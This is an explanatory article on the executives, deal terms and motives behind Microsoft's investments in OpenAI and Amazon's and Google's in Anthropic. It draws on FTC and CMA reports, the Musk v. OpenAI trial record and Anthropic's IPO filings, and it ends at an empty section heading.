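# The executives behind Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia's investments in AI labs

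## What the FTC's 2025 report found about the deals

Since 2019, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have put tens of billions of dollars into the labs that develop the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). The labs have in turn spent heavily on the investors' cloud services and chips. The sums are well known, but much less is public about the executives who negotiated the deals and the reasons they gave one another.

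The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer protection agency, compelled three of the investors and two labs to hand over internal documents. In January 2025, its staff published what they could in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report quotes what people inside the companies wrote about their motives but does not name those people.

AI labs need computing power for training, which runs huge amounts of data through specialised chips to produce a model, and for inference, the work the finished model does each time someone sends it a prompt. Both labs in the FTC's study rented this capacity from cloud providers, companies that let out servers in their own data centres together with storage, networking and cooling. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, and the industry calls their owners hyperscalers.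 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

An investor can take a stake in a lab in several ways. The simplest is equity, a share of the lab's ownership and earnings. Non-voting shares carry the financial claim but generally no vote. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Some investors replace part of the cash with cloud credits, which are free or prepaid computing. The deal may also include a cloud spending commitment, in which the lab promises to buy a set amount of computing from the investor.

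The team that acts for the investor also varies. Corporate development is the head-office team that negotiates acquisitions and strategic stakes, funded from the company's own balance sheet. A corporate venture arm is a separate unit that buys stakes in start-ups. Google's parent Alphabet has GV and CapitalG, Microsoft has M12 and Nvidia has NVentures. The people who sell cloud contracts are formally a third group.

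### How the FTC carried out the study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission demand documents and written answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied material through September 2024. The Commission chose these partnerships because they were the largest of their kind, according to press reports. Nvidia also invests in labs but received no order, and staff discussed it only as a supplier of chips and the software that runs on them.

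The FTC's orders required each company to explain every strategic rationale that it, or "any of its officers, directors, or employees", had discussed or contemplated. Each company also had to give the subject, personnel and dates of its regular meetings with its partner. The FTC therefore probably has the names of many of the people who made the deals. But it must protect confidential commercial information, so staff merged or anonymised what they published and blacked out much of the rest.

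For the size of the deals, staff relied on press reports and company statements.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Lab's reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions", with no exact figure |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment that came with the second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

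These figures are from January 2025, and Amazon's and Google's own filings give later ones for their stakes in Anthropic. The figures are also not fully comparable. Microsoft had confirmed $13 billion of its total in a securities filing, but the other $750 million is from a newspaper report. Google's total includes a promise of "up to" $2 billion. In the last row, Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend more on Google's cloud services than Google had promised to invest in Anthropic.

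### The terms

The cloud companies got significant equity or rights to profits, and a share of the labs' revenue. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was capped, reportedly at $92 billion. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. At least some of the companies recognised in their documents that the investor might buy the lab outright, though others were less receptive.

On investors' influence over the labs, FTC staff wrote only that "at least one" partnership let the investor's leadership consult with or advise the lab. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviewed the same three partnerships under merger law, named companies more freely. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon made its first $4 billion investment through two convertible notes, $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024.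 Both could convert only into non-voting equity. Amazon also got the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues.

Google had a similar right under a side letter, a private supplement to the main contracts, which the two companies first signed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), British officials learned of these rights only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

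Microsoft, by contrast, held an observer's seat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent until July 2024. It also had contractual approval rights, which let it block certain decisions. Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. From 2019 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, whereas Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google were non-exclusive. FTC staff also found that, in at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before the model reached the partner's cloud.

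The labs got computing at a discount, and some of their discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. Advertised discounts could already be large; Google publicly offered around 56% off some AI servers for a three-year commitment. The study did not cover the discounts other big customers negotiate privately, so it's unclear from the study how unusual the labs' terms were. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and said in 2020 that it was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world.

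In return, the investors received technical and financial information about the labs. More than one partnership gave them access to core model technology, in some cases with rights to test or sell it. At least one let the companies place engineers in each other's teams, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. At least one contract required the partners to share financial and performance information, and one investor looked at weekly revenue trends.

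The partners also designed chips together. Anthropic has said that it works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, on future versions of Amazon's Trainium chip. Customers can only rent these chips from Amazon, so a lab that writes its software for them has a harder time leaving Amazon. Changing cloud providers is slow even without that complication. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and a change in its public code suggests the move was still under way 17 months later.

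### Circular spending in numbers

FTC staff called it "circular spending" when an investment comes back to the investor as payment for cloud services. In its first round with Anthropic, for example, Amazon invested $4 billion, and according to press reports that FTC staff cited, Anthropic agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years.

Amazon's net cost depends on what AWS spends to serve Anthropic. If, hypothetically, chips, power and buildings cost AWS 60 cents for every dollar Anthropic pays, AWS would spend $2.4 billion to earn $4 billion in cloud fees. Those fees would offset Amazon's $4 billion investment, so its net outlay would be $2.4 billion for a stake priced at $4 billion. If Anthropic failed after spending everything it promised, Amazon would lose $2.4 billion instead of $4 billion. This is roughly what FTC staff meant when they wrote that circular spending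 may be a way to reduce the potential loss.

The calculation holds only if AWS would not otherwise have built or sold that capacity. If another customer would have paid the same $4 billion for it, Amazon gives up $1.6 billion in profit by serving Anthropic. The stake then costs Amazon $2.4 billion + $1.6 billion = $4 billion, so the circular spending saves it nothing. If the other customer would have paid more because Anthropic gets a discount, the stake costs Amazon more than its price.

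| What AWS could have done with the same capacity | Profit given up | Amazon's net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it would not have built it) | $0 | $2.4 billion |
| Sold half of it at the same price | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Sold all of it at the same price | $1.6 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Sold all of it for $5 billion | $2.6 billion | $5.0 billion |

The example leaves out tax and interest. Including interest would make the deal look worse for Amazon, which paid within about six months but collects over five years. Evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests that the lower rows are closer to the truth. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, Amazon said much the same that October, and one cloud company wrote internally in 2023 that it was turning away start-ups that wanted chips for short periods. The popular idea that the investors were getting their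 stakes almost for free is hard to defend in a shortage, but it becomes more plausible if supply catches up with demand before the five years are over.

### The reasons people gave inside the companies

The investors were nevertheless thinking about the cloud contract. One company listed its strategic rationales for its partnership, and the first was the opportunity for a large cloud commitment. One cloud company also took reassurance from the fact that if the lab ran out of money, the company could resell the servers or use them itself. These two thoughts are in some tension, because finding another buyer easily would make the bet safer but would also make the lab's promise to buy less valuable.

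Investors also had technological reasons for the deals. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, at which point the lab would be a rival. By contrast, executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI, given what they had already invested in their partner. They were relying on the lab for work their company would otherwise do itself.

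A third reason for the deals was to help plan data centres, which companies must do years ahead. One investor wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", and expected its chips, networks and data centres to compete better as a result. At least one also wanted to make sure that a major lab was not training its models solely on a competitor's chips. One company wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it risked having no part in developing the intellectual property needed to build and run AI applications.

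The redactions make it impossible to tell whether these remarks came from one company or all three, or whether the writer was a chief executive or a junior analyst preparing slides, so it would be a mistake to read them as a single strategy. When FTC staff did name cloud executives, it was mostly to repeat public remarks. The report cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for telling an interviewer in November 2023 that Microsoft could carry on its work with OpenAI's technology even if OpenAI disappeared. It cites Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, for comments on capital spending. Staff credited neither of them with structuring a deal.

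At least one of the cloud companies had said publicly that its investment was separate from the lab's cloud commitment, and that one team decided to invest while another negotiated the cloud contract. But FTC staff found that "multiple respondents may view investments as linked to cloud spending commitments". Their example from the papers was the list with the cloud commitment at the top.

Both could be true, since two teams can negotiate two contracts while the senior executives above them weigh the contracts together. But in that case the separation of the teams is weak evidence about motive, and the executives with authority over both teams matter most. Staff did not establish who they were. In a blog post accompanying the study, the FTC's technologists listed as an open question how the cloud companies share information between their investment divisions, cloud teams and AI developers.

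### Disagreement at the Commission

The report presents the views of FTC staff, which are not necessarily the Commission's. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they said the study was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Many of the findings apply to "at least one" partnership, which may mean only one.

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, but they disagreed about Section 5, where staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, took the more critical view, saying in the FTC's announcement that the study showed how such partnerships can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key inputs and expose sensitive information in ways that undermine fair competition.

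Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, advised readers to skip Section 5 or to read it "with tremendous skepticism". Staff had finished within a year and had looked at three partnerships between five companies. He thought this was no basis for broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves, and pointed out that staff had conceded as much. But he also wanted the Commission to make sure that large incumbents did not control AI innovators in order to blunt a competitive threat.

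Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined him in rejecting Section 5, but thought the study clearly showed that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant part in shaping AI markets. She suggested that a future inquiry might examine whether contracts between such companies include terms that restrict free speech.

Ferguson has the stronger argument about method, since staff collected no evidence from the start-ups and rival cloud providers that the deals might have harmed. However, his objection does not apply to the contract terms or most of the internal remarks about motive, which staff set out in Section 4, and no commissioner dissented from that section.

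### What regulators have done since

Ferguson soon replaced Khan as chair and inherited an antitrust investigation of Microsoft that had begun before the study came out. Fortune (2024) reported in November 2024 that Khan had approved a demand for information, hundreds of pages long, about Microsoft's cloud, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI businesses. By March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Ferguson and his new head of competition, Daniel Guarnera, were responsible for the case.

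The FTC's investigation of Microsoft was still active in February 2026. By then, at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors had received demands for information, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The investigation mainly concerns whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of business computing, a broader question than its stake in OpenAI. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the significance of the FTC's partnership study uncertain, because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation appeared to be changing the agency's priorities.

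In Britain, the CMA has closed all three of its cases without a full merger investigation, each for a different reason. It ended the Amazon inquiry in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%, so it never had to decide whether Amazon could influence Anthropic. It did consider that question for Google, and concluded in November 2024 that Google had not acquired "material influence", the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises.

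Microsoft's case was closer. The CMA had begun looking at it in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days, possibly in part because of Microsoft. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that Microsoft acknowledged it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. It was too late to review how Microsoft had gained that influence, so officials asked whether it had since gained control.

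In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, although it described Microsoft's influence as high. One important reason was that in January 2025 Microsoft had given up part of its exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, which allowed OpenAI to buy some of it elsewhere. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. As of June 2026, the last entry on the CMA's public case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), was the publication of the full decision in April 2025.

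## Microsoft: what its executives wrote and said under oath

Far more is public about Microsoft's executives than about those of the other investors, because Elon Musk took the company to court. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting them. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent most of the case to trial, Musk had to show that Microsoft actually knew of the wrongdoing it had allegedly aided. To find out what its executives had known, his lawyers obtained emails, board memos and depositions (sworn testimony given before a trial). In May 2026, Satya Nadella and two of his colleagues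 testified before a jury in Oakland, California.

The record is lopsided. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 court documents in early 2026 and described the latest batch as a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Microsoft's lawyers were selective too, and one of them, Jay Jurata, said in Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that they had been disciplined about which witnesses to call. The old emails are better evidence of what executives thought at the time than their testimony years later on behalf of a defendant, but emails that would have helped Microsoft may be missing.

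### Who did what

Nadella said in his deposition that he and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, drove the decision to invest in OpenAI in 2019. Scott made the technical case, and he and Amy Hood, the finance chief, took it to the board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, wrote to the board about the much larger 2023 investment.

Michael Wetter, the dealmaker among them, leads corporate development and has worked at Microsoft for almost 20 years, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. AIChief's *Microsoft's Mike Wetter Takes the Stand*, a brief summary of The Verge's trial coverage, credits him with a significant role in the 2021 and 2023 agreements with OpenAI. It's unclear from this second-hand account whether he negotiated the terms himself or supervised the people who did.

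There is no comparable evidence for Chris Young, who ran Microsoft's business development group, or for its venture arm, M12. GeekWire mentions neither in its long account of the documents. That doesn't prove they had no part, because Musk's lawyers had no particular reason to look for them. But Scott and Hood made the 2019 request to the board for money, which suggests Microsoft handled OpenAI well above the level of its venture arm.

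### A showcase customer that became too expensive

Amazon's backing of OpenAI first drew Microsoft's interest. In December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding with AWS among its donors, Nadella asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" By August 2016 Microsoft staff had prepared a slide deck on winning OpenAI over to Azure. OpenAI was then getting $50 million of computing from AWS for $10 million, and the contract was soon due for renewal. The staff expected a deal to bring a "halo effect" for Azure's new servers, a reputation for leadership in AI, and a new audience of developers and start-ups.

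Altman got $50 million of computing from Microsoft over three years, which he described to Musk as a donation. Nadella disagreed at the trial. According to Quartz, he said the arrangement had been commercial from the start and that Microsoft had offered low prices in the hope of promotional benefits.

In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips so that OpenAI could train software to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that August that the cost made the deal a "non-starter". Zander thought that associating with Altman and Musk would help Azure and that such a large order would be good for its supply chain. "But I won't take a complete bath to do it," he wrote. OpenAI took the project to Google.

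By January 2018 another executive, Brett Tanzer, was struggling to find anyone inside Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal. Scott complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable AI chips. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Scott worried most that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and disparage Azure if Microsoft refused, but he was not sure that avoiding this was worth the price. Nadella testified that by 2018 OpenAI's computing bills had grown too large for Microsoft to treat as a marketing expense, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*.

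In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans, since he could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers made the email their main evidence that Microsoft had understood the problem before it invested. Scott testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue such plans, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. Later that year, over dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit arm. Scott's explanation is plausible but convenient, and he first gave it in public eight years after he wrote the email.

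### Alarm about Google

Scott's opinion changed the following year, and he explained why in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. The thread, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), was already public as an exhibit in the Google antitrust case, so Musk's lawyers did not choose it.

Scott wrote that he had been "highly dismissive" of AI labs while they were competing to play games, but took them more seriously when they applied the same infrastructure to language. Google had built a language model called BERT. Even with Google's design to work from, Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months before Microsoft began, which gave it a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models. Scott could already see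 the results in Google's search engine and in Gmail. He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood the same day, saying it explained why he wanted to do the deal.

Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, according to Nadella's deposition. Scott answered this objection in the memo that he and Hood sent to the board that month, asking it to approve a $1 billion investment. He wrote that Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make its own programme slow and risky, GeekWire reported from the trial. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure so that Microsoft could learn what kind of data centres it had to build. Google's own researchers gave it such a workload. One investor in the FTC's study gave a similar reason when it called its partnership a "crystal ball".

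OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In July 2019 Hood wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she did not find it "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She was more interested in the cloud revenue, noting that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would be worth far more to Microsoft than its capped return.

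Her email helps answer a question that FTC staff left open, whether the cloud companies decided on their investments and cloud contracts separately. At Microsoft, at least the top executives did not. The finance chief who took the investment to the board was counting on the cloud revenue. Nadella testified that all three of the big deals had both a technology and an investment component, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

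### Thirteen billion dollars and the fear of becoming IBM

The amounts and caps below come from the judge's order on FindLaw.

| Date | Investment | Most Microsoft could collect | Multiple | What else Microsoft got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | Exclusive supply of cloud computing, and an exclusive one-year licence to sell one model |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | Wider rights to sell OpenAI's technology |
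| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 | Further rights to its intellectual property |
| Late 2024 | $0.75 billion | Not given | – | – |

The last row confirms the $750 million figure, for which FTC staff had only a newspaper as a source. The companies did not make the 2021 investment public until January 2023. While they were negotiating it, Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

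By 2022 Nadella was worried about Microsoft depending on OpenAI. In April, while Microsoft was considering investing a further $10 billion, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer and keep the right to sell it to others, and Microsoft went on to surpass IBM. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that investing was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it had to take scarce computing away from its own AI teams. He therefore wanted Microsoft to have access to OpenAI's intellectual property and to keep building up its own knowledge. The unnamed cloud executives in the FTC's report who did not want to pay for generative AI twice had reasoned similarly.

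Microsoft also wanted evidence of sales. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people at OpenAI cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure before they could justify the next investment. This is Altman's account of what the two men said, and he had his own reasons to want a sales target.

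In January 2023 Smith sent the board a memo about the new investment. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, presented the memo as a projection that Microsoft would make $92 billion on $13 billion. Nadella replied that the return could just as easily have been zero. The first three caps in the table add up to exactly $92 billion, and California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reports that the contract called this sum the "target redemption amount". It was the most Microsoft could collect if OpenAI did extremely well, so it is weak evidence of what Smith expected.

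Molo also said that the 20% annual increases would double the $92 billion within four years. That is correct only if they apply to the whole sum, but in the judge's order they apply to the $60 billion cap from 2023. After four increases that cap would be about $124 billion, and the $32 billion from the earlier deals would bring the total to about $156 billion.

### What Microsoft spent and earned

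Wetter gave the jury two figures that are easy to misuse. The first, about $9.5 billion, was the revenue Microsoft had received directly from the partnership. GeekWire dates it to the end of March 2025, but The Verge's *Jury is here. We are now finishing a video deposition from Friday* (2026) gives it as the total on 8 September 2025. Most likely, Wetter gave his deposition in September and used accounts that ended in March.

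The second figure, "upwards of $100 billion", was Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI. It covers the $13 billion of investments, building data centres and running OpenAI's computing, up to the end of Microsoft's financial year in June 2026, according to Miami Herald's *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership* (2026). Wetter said many of these costs came before any revenue, because Microsoft had to build the infrastructure first.

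Subtracting the revenue from the spending does not give Microsoft's loss, because the spending figure covers 15 more months, at a time when both were growing quickly, and much of the money paid for buildings and servers that Microsoft still owns. The revenue figure also depends on what is counted. The Information, a technology publication, counted more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025 by including Azure rentals, revenue-sharing payments and sales of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Still, Wetter's figures show that the $13 billion was a small part of what Microsoft had at risk. If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft would have needed other customers for tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centres.

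### Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

Microsoft never had a vote on OpenAI's board, only an observer's seat that it gave up in 2024. Wetter said in his deposition that the company had "zero voting rights." Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had control by other means.

The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft a veto over "Major Decisions" by OpenAI's for-profit arm, which included changes to its structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed approval from a majority of investors, weighted by how much each had put in, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money. Wetter agreed under cross-examination that Microsoft's share had at one point reached 98% and that this gave it effective approval rights over major transactions. The increase made little difference, since any share above half was enough for a veto.

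Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never refused a request. This helps Microsoft less than it seems to, because OpenAI may have avoided asking for anything it expected Microsoft to reject.

The events of November 2023 are better evidence of whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, and Murati phoned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Microsoft would not have found out that way if it had controlled OpenAI. Over the weekend, however, Smith's team set up a subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion. Hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft, and the board took Altman back within days.

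While negotiating his return, Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Smith about candidates for a new board. Scott answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* identified her from an unredacted exhibit. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and to the investor Bing Gordon, a former Amazon board member, because of their ties to competitors. He said OpenAI could have ignored him. Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined in March 2024.

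Molo also asked Nadella about his podcast remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella said he had been talking about the technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He generally maintained that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026) reported.

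On this evidence, Microsoft could stop OpenAI from changing its structure but could not direct its day-to-day work. Microsoft had the most influence when OpenAI was in trouble, mainly because it could afford to hire all of OpenAI's staff. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had reached much the same view in 2025.

### The renegotiations of 2025 and 2026

The veto became valuable when OpenAI decided to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent by then.

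The two sides had to value OpenAI in order to convert Microsoft's capped claims into ordinary shares. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. Microsoft probably gained from a low figure. If its claims had been worth $60 billion, for instance, they would have converted into at least a third of the company at Morgan Stanley's values but 17% at Goldman's.

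A non-binding agreement in September 2025 set Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 32.5%. By the time the deal closed on 28 October, new shares from the SoftBank round had reduced it to about 27%. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion, that stake was worth $135 billion, roughly ten times what Microsoft had invested and above the original $92 billion cap. The deal also removed the caps.

OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal on new computing that it had obtained in January. It kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Under the earlier contracts, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work. Under the new deal, an independent panel would have to confirm any such declaration.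 Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* noted that the deal also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own and work with other partners. Microsoft invested in Anthropic the following month.

Less is known about the executives' reasons for this deal than for the earlier ones. The judge restricted questions about it because it took place after Musk sued.

The October terms lasted about six months. In April 2026, as the trial was beginning, the companies ended what remained of their exclusivity and dropped the AGI clause. OpenAI can now sell its products on any cloud, although Microsoft said they would still normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032, but OpenAI may license the same technology to others. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft 20% until 2030, up to a limit. *OpenAI ends its exclusive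 partnership with Microsoft* describes the limit as unspecified, but The Information later reported it as $38 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue, more than nine times its 2025 revenue.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's own tweet from September 2020, which said that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", had helped to prove that he sued too late. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen ended his closing argument by telling the jury to remember it.

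The jury never considered whether Microsoft had aided and abetted any wrongdoing, because the claims against OpenAI failed, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. It also did not have to decide whether a veto over major decisions amounts to control. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she agreed with it. In late May, Musk was asking for her permission to appeal, and his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI were still pending.

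## Amazon and Google: what company filings show

Musk's lawsuit forced Microsoft to release emails and testimony, but nothing comparable is public for Amazon and Google. Most of what is public about their deals with Anthropic comes from securities filings. The fullest is Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its shares began trading. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) counts 33 exhibits, including Anthropic's financing agreements with both companies. The filings give the terms in much more detail than FTC staff could, but contracts and accounts reveal little about who negotiated a deal.

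### The executives

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has the clearest public connection to the Anthropic deals. He was the only Amazon executive quoted in the company's announcement of its April 2026 investment, and he was still explaining Amazon's AI strategy to investors that October.

Adam Selipsky ran AWS when Amazon invested its first $4 billion in Anthropic. Matt Garman succeeded him in June 2024 and was in charge for the second $4 billion, which he publicly linked to AWS's chips and its sales of Anthropic's models. Peter Krawiec ran corporate and business development when Amazon first invested. His job makes him the most likely negotiator, but Amazon didn't name him or anyone else as the negotiator in its announcements.

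Don Harrison headed corporate development at Google when the company first invested in Anthropic in 2022. Thomas Kurian, who took over Google Cloud in 2019, spoke for the partnership in 2023 and again in 2025. Google has not said what part either man played in the negotiations. Alphabet's 2026 filings do not name Anthropic and refer only to "a private company", according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

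Google's investment in Anthropic does not appear to have gone through Alphabet's venture arms. Anthropic named Google LLC, the main operating company, as the buyer of the shares it sold to Google at the listing. The venture arms have backed other labs. CapitalG, under Laela Sturdy, led a 2023 funding round for Magic, which trains coding models, and a 2025 round for Physical Intelligence, which trains models to control robots. In January 2026, GV, under David Krane, joined the first funding round for Humans&, a lab started by former Anthropic, xAI and Google researchers.

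### The investments in Anthropic

| Date | Investor | Amount | Form or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Google | $300 million | A stake of about 10% |
| 2023–24 | Amazon | $8 billion | Convertible notes |
| 2023 and 2025 | Google | Up to $2 billion, then a reported $1 billion | Non-voting |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred shares |
| April 2026 | Amazon | Up to $20 billion more | Milestones; Amazon had paid $5 billion of it by June |
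| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion | Committed |
| April 2026 | Google | Up to $30 billion more | Google can attach revenue targets |
| November 2026 | Google | $10 billion | Shares at the listing price |

Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026 and could still invest another $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which drew on Amazon's quarterly report. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing. Using it reduced what remained under a linked financing agreement, so the last row of the table is not entirely additional to the $30 billion.

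Amazon got a very good price for the Anthropic shares it bought in April. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money. Investors who put in $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion paid the same price, if that valuation included their money, as such figures usually do. Bloomberg took the $350 billion figure as a sign that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other recent investors. Amazon's price was good because by April others were offering to invest at more than $800 billion, a valuation at which its $5 billion of shares would have cost more than $10 billion.

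The two companies set different conditions on their later payments. Amazon said only that its further $20 billion depended on "certain commercial milestones". Rijo found that the exhibits tie Amazon's funding to units of computing capacity and Google's to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic blacked out the numbers in both cases, so readers can't tell how demanding the targets are. Amazon appears to pay more as Anthropic takes more capacity, whereas Google can make its money depend on how well Anthropic's business does.

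In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and at least about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. Both sums are due "regardless of actual usage", according to the final prospectus (the version of the filing that goes to investors), which Lichtenberg (2026) quotes in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. In 2023, Anthropic had reportedly promised AWS about as much as Amazon was investing. The Amazon commitment is now about six times what Amazon has invested, so the circular spending that FTC staff described can explain only a small part of it.

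Anthropic owes Google a minimum of about $16.5 billion a year, compared with $11 billion a year for Amazon. Yet in a May 2026 funding announcement, which the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026) also published, Anthropic called AWS its primary cloud provider and training partner. That description is therefore a weak guide to where Anthropic will spend most.

### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

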